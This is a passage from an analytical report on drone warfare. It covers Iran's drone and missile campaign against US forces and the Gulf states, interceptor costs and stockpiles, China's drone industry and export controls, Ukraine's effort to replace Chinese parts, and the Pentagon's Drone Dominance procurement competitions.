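A few drones did serious harm. One killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, the deadliest strike on US troops in the war. Horowitz and Kahn write that Iran's drone attacks also destroyed American radar systems, which the defenders needed to stop missiles as well as drones. Drones and missiles damaged radar and fuel tanks at Kuwait's airport, and drones hit ports and fuel stores in Oman. In the crowded sky, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake.

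### The American copy

The United States used its own version of the Shahed on the first day of the war. SpektreWorks, a small Arizona company, makes the drone, called LUCAS (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System), and had it ready in about 18 months. Defense News (2026) reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had confirmed LUCAS's first combat use. Within a week, the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, had called it indispensable, according to TWZ, an outlet that had campaigned for the Pentagon to buy such drones.

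The LUCAS drone was probably too scarce to have been indispensable. DefenseScoop's *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, put the stock "in the dozens" and said the drone was not yet in full-rate production. Even 100 LUCAS drones, each hitting a different target, would have hit less than 1 per cent of the 13,000 targets that American forces struck before the ceasefire.

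LUCAS is also a weaker weapon than the Shahed. According to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, it costs $35,000, flies roughly 500 miles and carries a 40-pound warhead. *Iran's Drone Advantage* lists the Shahed at about the same price, with a range of at least 940 miles and a payload of 110 to 330 pounds.

The price of delivering a pound of payload shows where such a drone is useful:

| American weapon | Price | Payload | Price per pound |
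|---|---|---|---|
| Guided bomb (JDAM) | Under $100,000 | 1,000 lb | Under $100 |
| LUCAS | $35,000 | 40 lb | $875 |
| Stealthy cruise missile (JASSM) | $2.6 million | 1,000 lb | $2,600 |

The LUCAS drone is much cheaper than the cruise missile but far more expensive than the bomb. The bomb's price excludes the aircraft that drops it, which has to fly close to the target. The United States soon destroyed enough of Iran's air defences to use bombs for most strikes, so it needed cheap long-range drones much less than Iran or Ukraine did. The comparison would favour LUCAS more against an enemy whose air defences survived.

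American forces kept using the LUCAS drone when fighting resumed. *The American Shahed* (Prentis, 2026) reports that Central Command announced attacks with one-way aerial and sea drones in July. Iran said it shot down a LUCAS that month and another over Bandar Abbas in October. The United States had not confirmed the second loss when *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* (DeCamp, 2026) reported Iran's claim.

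### The price of stopping a hundred drones

A hundred Shaheds at $35,000 each cost Iran $3.5 million. The table shows what the defender would spend by firing one weapon at each drone.

| Defence | Price per shot | Cost for 100 drones | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | $400 million | 114 |
| AIM-120 air-to-air missile | $1.03 million | $103 million | 29 |
| Sidewinder air-to-air missile | $447,000 | $44.7 million | 13 |
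| Coyote, an American interceptor drone | $125,000 | $12.5 million | 3.6 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000–4,000 | $200,000–400,000 | 0.06–0.11 |

If each weapon succeeds 80 per cent of the time, 20 drones get through in every row. A defender with Patriots would spend $387.5 million more than one with Coyotes and suffer the same damage. Real success rates differ, and a fighter has to be in the air before it can fire a missile, so the table is only a guide.

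The $400 million example is also largely hypothetical. CSIS found that the United States rarely used Patriots against cheap drones, though the Gulf states may have done so in the first days. They mostly relied on helicopters and aircraft with guns, and on air-to-air missiles. American forces also had Coyotes and laser-guided rockets, but too few of them. The more realistic comparison is therefore with the AIM-120, an air-to-air missile that costs 29 times as much as the drone, which is a quarter of the ratio usually quoted.

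### When the interceptors run out

Wayne Hughes's salvo model, which he devised for warships firing missiles at each other, shows why numbers can matter more than money. In its simplest form:

targets destroyed = (weapons arriving − weapons stopped) ÷ hits needed per target

Suppose that 1,000 drones attack a defender who has 600 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of success:

600 × 0.80 = 480 stopped

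1,000 − 480 = 520 unstopped

One in five of the first 600 drones gets past the defence, and every drone after that does. Increasing the attack from 600 drones to 1,000 more than quadruples the number that get through, from 120 to 520. With an interceptor for every drone, only 200 of the 1,000 would get through. If each target takes two hits to destroy, 520 drones could destroy up to 260 targets.

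Firing two interceptors at each drone would make this worse. If the shots are independent, a pair stops a drone 96 per cent of the time, but 600 interceptors would cover only 300 drones and stop 288. The other 712 would get through. Firing twice is often sensible for a defender with plenty of interceptors, but usually not for one about to run out.

Lockheed Martin made roughly 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, so an attack like this would use up a year's output. The United States began the war with a larger stockpile of about 2,330, according to CSIS estimates in Small Wars Journal, but about half of each year's production goes to other countries. An interceptor in Qatar also can't protect a refinery in Saudi Arabia, so the salvo model applies to each defended place separately, and a base can run out while the country still has hundreds of missiles.

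Iran never managed an attack of 1,000 drones on one place. It launched 867 at several countries on 1 March, and for the rest of that week it launched fewer than 400 drones and missiles a day at the Gulf states. Russia has routinely launched 700 a day at Ukraine. Iran's campaign wore down interceptor stocks over weeks rather than overwhelming the defenders in a single night.

### Which weapons emptied the stocks

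American forces fired an estimated 1,060 to 1,430 Patriot interceptors in the 39 days before the ceasefire, or 27 to 37 a day. Lockheed Martin was making fewer than two a day. By the end of July the United States had between 759 and 827 left, about a third of its pre-war stock, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Its stock of THAAD interceptors, which hit ballistic missiles at greater heights, had fallen from 452 to between 234 and 278.

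Most of the interceptors were fired at ballistic missiles, although these losses are often cited as evidence of what drones can do. American and allied forces fired at least 1,700 Patriots in five weeks, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026), and six Arab states reported about 1,560 missiles over the whole 39 days. Neither count is complete, but together they suggest that few Patriots were left for the more than 4,400 drones.

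Drones may still have contributed indirectly, because fighters patrolling for them were unavailable for other work and losing radars would have made missile defence harder. But if Iran had launched only drones, the United States would probably have kept most of its Patriot interceptors.

### What the price ratio leaves out

Whether an interceptor is worth its price depends on the value of what the drone would hit, which the cost-exchange ratio leaves out. If nothing cheaper is within reach, a $4 million Patriot with an 80 per cent chance of success is worth firing at a drone that would otherwise do more than $5 million of damage ($4 million ÷ 0.80). For a Coyote, the threshold is about $156,000. An oil refinery or a barracks full of soldiers easily exceeds both thresholds.

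When stocks are low, a Patriot interceptor's price understates its value. A Patriot fired at a drone can't be used later against a ballistic missile, and CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* finds no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD for stopping ballistic missiles. A commander with few interceptors left might reasonably let a drone hit an empty warehouse.

A defender can also attack the drones before they take off. In the first four days Iran launched over 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles, according to CSIS, but after a week its drone launches had fallen by 83 per cent and its missile launches by 90 per cent. American and Israeli aircraft were bombing its launchers, stocks and factories, with a degree of control over Iranian airspace that Ukraine has never had over Russia's. Israel reported that 70 per cent of the ballistic missile launchers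 were out of action by day 16.

The bombing probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Launches at the Gulf states had already dropped by more than two-thirds on 2 March, too soon for the loss of factories to matter, since Iran had large stocks. CSIS interprets the pattern as a planned shock followed by a slower campaign. In another analysis, it also cites damaged command links and a wish to save ammunition. After weeks of bombing, Iran could still hit energy sites with small numbers of drones.

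Cheap weapons can also have the cost advantage over drones. Iran brought down dozens of Reapers, large American surveillance and attack drones, worth more than $1 billion in total, according to Ars Technica's *US seeks cheaper hunter-killer drones after Iran destroys $1B worth of Reapers* (2026). The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit said increasingly cheap anti-aircraft weapons had made it unsustainable to use aircraft that cost over $30 million each for such missions.

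### How much of the war was about drones

On the American and Israeli side, crewed aircraft and missiles did nearly all the damage. The United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk and about 1,100 JASSM cruise missiles before the ceasefire, and bombs accounted for most of the later strikes. AI software helped staff process targets, but after day 10 the American pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS attributes this pace to aircraft maintenance, tired crews and the time needed to find and check new targets, of which AI can speed up only the last.

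Drones made up about three-quarters of the weapons Iran launched at Arab states and were probably its best means of hurting its neighbours' economies. They did not stop the bombing, and CSIS judged in July that Iranian attacks had caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but had not diminished American and allied operations. Iran also had other ways to pressure its enemies, including ballistic missiles and, by its own account in December, naval mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

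The war is therefore good evidence that a weaker country can use cheap drones to keep hurting a stronger one. It is poor evidence that having more drones wins wars, and even poorer evidence about AI, because a basic Shahed barely uses it.

### More missiles first, then cheaper drones

Governments responded mainly by ordering more expensive interceptors. On 10 April, two days after the ceasefire, the Pentagon announced a $4.76 billion contract to speed up Patriot production. Lockheed Martin plans to raise its Patriot output from 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030, according to CSIS, though Horowitz and Kahn gave 2027 as the target year. It also plans to raise its capacity to make THAAD interceptors from 96 a year to 400.

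In July Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV, reported a much larger Patriot contract, worth up to $58.6 billion, in *Pentagon hands Lockheed Martin nearly $59 billion deal as US stockpiles collapse* (2026). At $3.9 million each, that would pay for about 15,000 missiles, more than seven years of output at the planned rate. If the figure is right, it is probably the most the Pentagon could spend under the contract over many years.

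The Trump administration asked Congress for $95 billion for munitions in its 2027 defence budget and another $21 billion in a separate war request. CSIS estimates that it takes about 52 months to get from a budget proposal to the delivery of a complete order. According to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026), CSIS analysts expected stocks to recover only in 2029, even if the war did not resume. The war resumed in July. Even producing 2,000 Patriots a year would supply fewer than six a day, while American forces fired 27 to 37 a day in the spring.

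The shortage also made allies compete for the same missiles. In May, Volodymyr Zelensky wrote to Donald Trump with an urgent request for interceptors, and Switzerland threatened to buy a different system after learning that its Patriots might be late. The war therefore led to clearer competition between states for expensive interceptors than for cheap drones.

The United States increased its spending on cheap weapons, though from a much lower base. Congress had already set aside several billion dollars for low-cost systems in a 2026 budget law. In March the Pentagon planned to mass-produce the LUCAS attack drone (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War*, 2026). By October the Army was working out how to use it in the Pacific and Europe against targets that include warships (Trevithick and Altman, *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones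 Against Its Adversaries*, 2026). A month later the company Machina won $9 million to show that its robots could build the drone in shipping containers near the front (Altman, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*, 2026). The Defense Innovation Unit also asked companies for cheaper replacements for the Reaper, which it expects to lose in large numbers.

The United States asked Ukraine for help against drones within days of the first attacks, and Zelensky offered interceptor drones on 5 March. Bondar, who wrote CSIS's study of the Gulf campaign, argues that American forces should make such drones their first layer of defence and keep Patriots for missiles. She adds that they would need trained crews, and software to combine data from many sensors. The Gulf war supports both points, because American forces had cheap, effective interceptors but too few of them,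 and Kuwait's defenders could not always tell a friendly fighter from an Iranian attack.

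## China's civilian drone industry and its control of parts

Ukraine and Russia each make millions of drones, and both rely heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. China also has by far the largest civilian drone industry, which in a long war could probably make simple drones in greater numbers than any rival's. It is much less certain that those drones would survive jamming, and there is little public evidence of what the Chinese military has bought. China's hold over other countries' production is better documented. Its export licensing has already delayed parts and raised their prices, and Ukraine is finding some of those parts very hard to replace.

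### How much China makes

Official Chinese statistics give more detail on the industry's growth than on its size. Seetao's *Drone production surges by 37.3%, leading a new wave in the industry* (2026) cites the head of the National Bureau of Statistics as saying that civilian drone output rose 37.3 per cent in 2025. GMT8Press' *In 2025, the civilian drone production in Guangdong increased by 39%* (2026) reported that officials in Guangdong, the southern province that includes Shenzhen, put the province's growth at 39 per cent and its share of national output at over 90 per cent.

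China exported 3.29 million drones worth $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to a trade report by the University of International Business and Economics (2025) in Beijing. The average price was about $640, so most were probably small consumer models.

Two other official figures count registered aircraft rather than annual output. The aviation regulator had nearly 3.29 million drones on its register at the end of 2025, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China's Registered UAVs Jump 51 Pct in 2025* (2026). This total is close to the export figure only by coincidence, since it covers a fleet that owners built up over several years. The industry ministry keeps a separate register, with 5.29 million drones and other low-altitude aircraft from 1,081 companies, according to Xinhua's *China's low-altitude equipment sector grows fast during 2021-25* (2026).

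DJI, based in Shenzhen, accounts for over 70 per cent of personal drone sales worldwide, according to Datenna's *Civilian Skies Military Ties* (2026). The company is privately owned and publishes few production figures, except for its agricultural drones. It had shipped more than 200,000 of these in 2025 by mid-November, according to Xinhua's *DJI Agriculture reports strong 2025 performance* (2025). These drones carry heavy tanks of pesticide, and soldiers have already armed some of them, so they are probably the closest civilian equivalent to Ukraine's heavy bomber drones.

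China's share of the market for drone parts is harder to establish. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that China made more than three-quarters of the world's batteries and over 90 per cent of its rare-earth magnets, which drone motors need, but most of these batteries and magnets go into cars and other products. Comparable estimates for small motors, cameras and flight controllers are hard to find. A dozen Ukrainian manufacturers told the Associated Press that their magnets, motors, chips, thermal sensors and battery cells still come largely from China, according to ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026).

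### The estimate of 500,000 a month

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, estimates that China could quickly raise production to 500,000 drones a month, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Bloomberg*, 2026). Kommersant doesn't give the assumptions behind this capacity estimate, such as the type of drone, how long the increase would take, or whether the drones would come with warheads.

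China exported 492,300 drones of all types in September 2025 alone. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate presumably refers to military drones, because China had already roughly reached it if every small drone counts.

Half a million drones a month may be a fair guess for China in the early months of a war, but it is probably too low for a war that lasts a year or more. Ukraine, whose economy is a small fraction of the size of China's, plans to buy 9 million drones in 2026, or 750,000 a month.

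### Why civilian factories could matter in a war

The case for China as a drone power depends partly on the industries around its drone makers. A small electric drone consists mainly of a battery, motors, circuits that control the motors' speed, a camera, a radio and a small computer. Electric cars, phones and consumer drones use the same kinds of parts. Their makers buy these parts in enormous volumes, which keeps them cheap and supports many suppliers and engineers who know how to design for mass production. In a war, a government could send the parts to weapons factories and order consumer factories to make military drones.

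Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, describes how these industries strengthen one another. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that countries need battery and motor industries partly so that they can make drones in wartime. Horowitz argues more narrowly that commercial manufacturing is one ingredient of precise mass.

DJI also shipped 4.28 million handheld cameras in the second quarter of 2026, or about 1.4 million a month, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in 雷 (2026), *IDC最新报告：大疆手持智能相机全球市场份额达73%，运动相机蝉联全球榜首*. A camera factory already has a supply of batteries, image sensors and circuit boards, but it couldn't switch to drones quickly, because drones also need airframes, propellers and much stronger motors.

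Ukraine's experience supports only part of the argument, because Ukraine needed parts from a civilian industry but could buy them from another country. In 2022, 99 per cent of its drones came from China as complete systems, and now Ukrainians assemble 99 per cent of them at home, the analyst Cat Buchatskiy said in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*. Ukraine became one of the world's largest makers of military drones without a large electric car, phone or consumer drone industry of its own.

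Russia has also relied on Chinese companies. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Chinese companies help Russia produce drones for war* (Volokita, 2025), Aero-HIT, a company in the far eastern city of Khabarovsk, began working with Chinese firms in 2022 to set up mass production of front-line drones. It claimed it would be able to make up to 10,000 a month in 2025. A country can therefore do without its own civilian drone and parts industries as long as China is willing to sell to it, which China would not be if the two were at war.

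### From a consumer drone to a weapon

Some consumer drones are useful in war with little modification. In 2025, around 3,000 Ukrainian soldiers worked around the clock to fly reconnaissance drones, mostly DJI Mavics, along the whole front, according to *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (Schmidt, 2025).

A standard consumer drone is easy to jam, so an attack drone needs a different radio, a fibre-optic cable or terminal guidance. It also needs a warhead, which consumer electronics manufacturers have no experience of making.

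In October 2026 China's commerce ministry published a list of drone-related items that need an export licence (商务部, 2026). The list is a useful guide to the important technologies. Besides hardware, it includes technology for navigating by matching the terrain below, for satellite navigation that resists jamming, and for controlling drones in groups.

The guidance computers on Ukrainian and Russian drones are cheap, and China could surely make similar ones in large numbers. It would have more trouble knowing which designs to make, because jamming techniques change quickly and Chinese engineers have no front line of their own to learn from. They may learn something from Russian customers, but probably less than Ukrainian engineers learn by working beside combat units.

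The argument from civilian industry is also weaker for larger aircraft. A report by the CCID research institute (2025), a Chinese state body, covers medium and large drones, electric air taxis and anti-drone equipment. It praises the industry's progress but lists dependence on foreign core technology among its main problems.

The industry's geographic concentration is another weakness. If more than 90 per cent of China's civilian drones come from a single coastal province, an enemy with enough long-range missiles could attack most of the production there, whereas Ukraine's hundreds of small workshops are hard to destroy from the air. China could spread production out if it had time.

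### What the Chinese military has bought

China does not publish how many drones its armed forces buy. The most striking reported figure is an order for almost a million small attack drones, supposedly placed with the state-owned arms company Poly Technologies for delivery by 2026. No supporting contract, tender or delivery record appears to have become public.

The order would have been easy to fill. A million drones over two years is about 42,000 a month, less than a tenth of what China exported in September 2025. This makes the reported order believable, but it isn't evidence that anyone placed it.

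Procurement notices are firmer evidence, though the best-known series concerns defences against drones. China issued 87 notices for counter-drone technology in 2022, 122 in 2023 and 205 in 2024, according to The Cipher Brief. One notice may cover a single jammer or a thousand, so the series shows growing interest but is a poor measure of how much equipment China sought. It also suggests that Chinese planners expect to face large numbers of drones as well as use them.

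China is also developing ways to launch and control drones in groups. The Jiutian, a 15-ton uncrewed aircraft, made its first taxi runs in June 2025 and is meant to release more than 100 small attack drones in one flight, according to Defense-Aerospace's *China's Expanding Drone Arsenal Reveals Strength of Civil-Military Integration* (2025). Ukraine's "mothership" drones each carry two. But the Jiutian is large, and enemy fighters or missiles could shoot it down with all its drones on board.

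In 2026, engineers from CETC, a state-owned electronics group, said on Chinese state television that one person could control a swarm of 96 drones. They added that drones without any signal "still know how to complete the mission together", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). The institute finds the claim somewhat credible because Chinese civilian companies report similar advances.

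The number 96 is weak evidence by itself, because light-show companies fly thousands of drones from one computer by setting each drone's path in advance. The engineers' claim about drones without a signal would matter more if true. Drones that can't communicate can still follow a plan set before take-off, but they can't easily share the information that a target has moved or that another drone has already hit it. Nobody outside China appears to have tested how CETC's swarm performs under jamming, so it is unclear whether China is ahead of the small experiments in Russia and Ukraine.

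### Export controls, step by step

China began to restrict exports of certain drones and parts in 2023, according to *China Tightened Restrictions on Drone Supplies to the US*. In 2024 China also banned companies from exporting any drone, even one not on its export control list, if they knew or should have known that the buyer would use it for military purposes (chinatechbite, 2026, *The FCC Didn't Catch Everything*). An updated list of around 700 dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) took effect on 1 December 2024, according to the state-run Global Times. The ban on exports for military use has been easy to evade, since Ukrainian soldiers were still flying mostly Mavics the following summer.

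China next restricted raw materials. In April 2025 it began to require licences for certain rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. In October it widened those controls and added lithium battery technology. A month later, after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in South Korea, it paused the new measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause only until 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The pause covers the October additions, so the April licence requirements still appear to apply.

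China also took several steps in 2026 that affected particular countries or companies:

- On 24 June it put ten American organisations on its export control list, including the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* (2026).
- On 30 June it began to demand more detailed customs declarations for drones and their parts.
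- On 24 July it listed 14 European organisations, some of them in the drone industry, in response to EU sanctions on 14 Chinese and Hong Kong ones, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control*.
- On 5 August it began to review every export of listed drone items to the United States case by case, without the simpler procedures open to other buyers, according to 张 (2026), in *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to US*.

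The latest general change took effect on 18 November 2026. It loosened several rules, although headlines described it as a tightening. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that it reflected recent technical developments and China's opposition to the use of drones for "non-peaceful purposes" (Chen, 2026, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*). The table compares chinatechbite's summary of the August list with the ministry's new text. The rules on flight time apply to drones that can fly beyond the operator's line of sight.

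| Item | Needed a licence in August 2026 | Needs a licence from 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that flies for 1 to 3 hours | Always | Only if it can fly in gusts of 46 km/h, and exporters can use a simpler procedure |
| Drone that flies for 3 hours or more | Always | Always |
| Drone with a spray tank | 20 litres or more | More than 80 litres |
| Radio equipment | Range over 50 km, or controls more than 10 drones | Transmits at 1 watt or more, or controls more than 10 drones |
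| Engine | Over 16 kilowatts | Over 16 kilowatts, or a jet with at least 400 newtons of thrust |

The new rules also cover electric motors that meet all of four conditions, including a power of at least 3 kilowatts and a speed of no more than 3,000 revolutions a minute. Such motors turn the large propellers of heavy drones. The motors on an FPV drone are much smaller and spin several times faster, so the rules don't cover them.

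The rule treats autopilots differently, covering any that are specially designed for a drone, with no minimum performance. It could therefore apply to the cheap flight controllers in small attack drones, depending on how strictly officials read it.

Chinese customs officers can also delay parts that are not on the export control list. If a product's specifications are close to a limit on the list, the exporter has to declare them, and officers can hold the shipment while they check. China can therefore slow deliveries without refusing any licences.

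### Who has felt the controls

Chinese restrictions have delayed drone parts bound for Ukraine, raised costs and pushed manufacturers towards intermediaries in other countries, but they have not stopped the parts from arriving, ABC News reports. Ukrainian customs data show that China directly supplied nearly 90 per cent of the drone parts Ukraine imported in early 2024, but only 28 per cent between January and August 2026. The real fall was probably much smaller, because many parts that customs records list as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China.

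Militarnyi's *China to Tighten Export Controls on Drone Engines, Autopilots and Communication Systems* (2026) predicts that the Chinese government will readily license sales to Russia, while Ukraine will face more inspections and higher costs. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, nevertheless thanked China for the November rules, because some of the engines they cover are used in Russia's Shahed drones. He added that the rules did not cover other critical parts, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026).

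Vlasiuk's thanks may be premature. Drone engines above 16 kilowatts already needed a licence in August. If the Shahed's engines exceed that limit, Russia had been getting them either with Chinese approval or by evading the rules, and a new notice would change little without stricter enforcement.

Russia's dependence on China has grown over the same period. By spring 2026 it was getting nearly 90 per cent of its sanctioned technology from China, up from 80 per cent a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's sources, as reported by The Moscow Times. The share may have risen partly because other suppliers stopped selling, so China did not necessarily sell more.

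The clearest American case is Skydio, the largest US maker of small drones. After China sanctioned it in October 2024, its chief executive, Adam Bry, told customers that it would ration batteries to one per drone and did not expect new suppliers until spring 2025. Skydio had already moved much of its supply chain out of China, but the shortage of this one part still disrupted its deliveries for months.

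The August 2026 rule may do less damage than Skydio suffered. According to chinatechbite, China's list leaves out most ordinary DJI models, as well as ordinary batteries, low-power motors and standard cameras. The rule mainly affects powerful engines, specialised sensors and manufacturing know-how. But American companies still depend on Chinese batteries, motors and propellers, Kommersant reports, and China could add those to the list at any time. US rules against Chinese parts in military drones push manufacturers to find other suppliers regardless of China's list.

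Europe's dependence on China has been most visible in the exemption for Chinese drone parts that the EU added to its loan to Ukraine. Analysts told CNA that the exemption showed how deeply China is embedded in the supply chain (*Europe's race to arm Ukraine*, 2026). There is little public data yet on how the controls have affected prices in Europe or the United States.

### Replacing Chinese parts

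Ukraine has tried harder than any other country to replace Chinese parts, and its progress varies greatly by part. Most of the table comes from ABC News, and the figure for optical fibre comes from OSW.

| Part | What Ukrainian companies can do | What still ties them to imports |
|---|---|---|
| Flight controllers and other electronics | Make some of them | Chips, and Chinese products at roughly half the cost |
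| Motors | Make them | Magnets and copper |
| Batteries | Assemble them | The cells inside |
| Thermal cameras | Design them | Infrared sensors and lenses |
| Optical fibre | Buy it and wind it onto spools | About 90 per cent comes from China |

Final assembly was the easiest step to move to Ukraine. Moving production of motors and flight controllers took two or three years, and Ukraine now needs few Chinese ones. Vyriy, an FPV drone manufacturer, bought nearly 90 per cent of its components from China three years ago, and its founder says that 70 to 80 per cent now come from Ukraine. The company has also advertised a drone with only Ukrainian-sourced parts, though this is presumably just one of its models.

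A motor made in Ukraine still depends on China if its magnet is Chinese. Magnets, battery cells and sensors come from large specialised plants that a workshop can't copy. The manufacturers who spoke to the Associated Press did not expect to replace the Chinese versions of these parts soon.

Thermal cameras are especially hard to source without China. Their lenses often use germanium, a metal abundant in China, so Chinese lenses are far cheaper than European ones. American and European companies also make infrared sensors but sell most of them domestically. Andrii Taganskyi of Odd Systems, the camera maker that has since merged with The Fourth Law, said that if China stopped supplying Ukraine, "we are blinded". A shortage would impair AI guidance at night, when software that steers by camera needs a thermal one.

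China has suspended its restrictions on sales of germanium and several other minerals to American buyers until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). This gives the United States some protection for now, but a two-month pause is too short for a company to plan a factory around.

Switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60 per cent and cut production by a similar amount, according to Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer. His company benefits from cheap Chinese parts, so he may be inclined towards a high estimate. Applied to a $400 FPV drone, it gives:

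$400 × 1.6 = $640

With a fixed budget, the higher price alone would cut the number of drones by 37.5 per cent (1 − 1 ÷ 1.6). Yakovenko expects a fall of up to 60 per cent, so he seems to think Western suppliers couldn't provide enough parts even for the drones Ukraine could still afford. A 60 per cent fall would reduce a plan for 9 million drones to 3.6 million.

A richer country could pay $640 for an FPV drone, which would still cost far less than an anti-tank missile. The United States and Europe have the money to replace Chinese parts, but they would need several years to build enough factories for battery cells, magnets and sensors. If they waited until a war with China began, they would have to fight its first years with whatever parts they had in stock.

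## The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program

The Drone Dominance Program is the Pentagon's attempt to create a US industry for cheap attack drones by promising orders in advance. When the United States decided in 2025 to buy these drones in bulk, it had the world's largest defence budget but hardly any factories that could make them. By late 2026 the drones had improved and their basic price had fallen, but deliveries were late. The whole two-year programme would buy only about as many FPV drones as Ukraine makes in two weeks.

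### From Replicator to bulk orders

The Pentagon's earlier attempt was Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced in August 2023. She wanted to field thousands of attritable drones within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. The Pentagon kept many of the details secret, but press reports put deliveries by the August 2025 deadline in the hundreds. By then, Replicator had also taken on the task of buying defences against small drones (Albon, 2024, *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon’s Replicator buying push*).

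In July 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, launched Drone Dominance to buy many more small attack drones. The United States was then paying far more for them than Ukraine was. Warrior Maven reported that Owen West, who later became director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, put the price of one at $500 to $1,000 in Ukraine and at least $10,000 in the United States.

U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes the original plan, a $1 billion programme to buy about 340,000 drones over two years, with the price falling from $5,000 to $2,300 each. The budget has since grown to $1.1 billion, but officials now expect to buy fewer drones, at a final price of about $3,000 each. The programme covers only short-range drones. The Pentagon buys LUCAS, its copy of the Shahed, separately.

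### How a Gauntlet works

The programme has four rounds, roughly six months apart, and each includes a competition called a Gauntlet. The Pentagon publishes the price and the number of drones it will buy before companies enter, so they compete on quality rather than price. Economists call this an advance market commitment. A company has to pay for its own development and factory, but it knows beforehand how much revenue a win would bring.

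For the second round, the Pentagon set out the steps in S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026):

1. Companies bring at least 20 drones to a qualifying event at their own expense. In June 2026, 49 companies brought 79 designs to Michigan, according to the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the War Department.)
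2. The best entrants get a paid order for 120 drones. Any company that delivers late is out of the competition and loses the payment.
3. Soldiers train on the drones for about three days, then fly them in mock missions that the companies have not seen in full.
4. About five companies in each of two categories receive orders for 4,000 to 8,000 drones, depending on their rank.

Using soldiers as pilots makes the test more realistic, because a company's own expert can make a difficult drone look easy to fly. The fixed price gives the winners a reason to cut their costs, since they keep whatever they save. If they deliver more than five months after the order, they lose 20 per cent of the payment, and after eight months the Pentagon can cancel the rest.

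Some companies wanted more winners. Leo Burkardt, an Army officer who helps run the tests, replied that each extra model needs its own training, manuals and spare parts, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. Ukraine's drone forces, with more than 250 models, already face this problem. But Burkardt also wanted to avoid the Pentagon's old habit of giving one company a decade-long contract.

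Buying in rounds also limits how many outdated drones the Pentagon ends up with. Burkardt said experience in the field changes what soldiers need about every 45 days. A drone that arrives five months after its order could therefore be three cycles behind, unless its maker has updated it. Buying in rounds is still much better than buying all the drones at once in 2026. In the last round, the Pentagon plans to favour companies that can keep improving a drone while mass-producing it.

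### What the first two rounds achieved

| | Gauntlet 1 | Gauntlet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Date and place | February–March 2026, Georgia | August 2026, Colorado |
| Companies | About 25 | 19 |
| Flights | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Long-range result | 24% of drones reached 10 km | All 11 types reached 15 km |
| Drones bought | 30,000 ordered | About 60,000 planned |
| Price of each drone | About $5,000 | $3,500 or $4,500, plus $3,250 per munition |

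The second Gauntlet's flight and distance figures come from Harper (2026), *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. The number of flights in the first Gauntlet comes from Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*.

Range improved between the two Gauntlets, but probably by less than it seems. In the first, the Pentagon wanted drones that could do well at both long-range and close-quarters missions. In the second, companies could enter a drone for just one type of mission, and the qualifying event had already removed long-range designs that couldn't fly 10 kilometres. Range is also only part of what makes a drone useful, and outsiders can't compare the drones' hit rates with those in Ukraine because the Pentagon publishes its rankings but not its scoring method.

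Perennial Autonomy, founded by Eric Schmidt, won the long-range category. Neros, a California company started by two competitive drone racers in 2023, came first at close quarters, where drones have to fly into buildings and trenches, and third at long range. Terrill (2026) reported in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* that the Pentagon ordered 8,000 drones from Perennial and 14,000 from Neros.

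The programme has also begun to buy reusable bomber drones like the ones Ukraine flies. It set aside $32 million to buy 1,200 of them, about $27,000 each, through a separate competition planned for October, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Launches New 'Gauntlet' Mission C Competition*.

### The price of 60,000 drones

Officials called the second round's drones cheaper than the first's. If the Pentagon buys 30,000 for each mission, as it projected, the drones alone will cost:

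30,000 × $4,500 + 30,000 × $3,500 = $240 million

That is an average of $4,000, a fifth less than in the first round. But the Pentagon also wants munitions, either live or for training, with at least 60 per cent of the drones:

36,000 × $3,250 = $117 million

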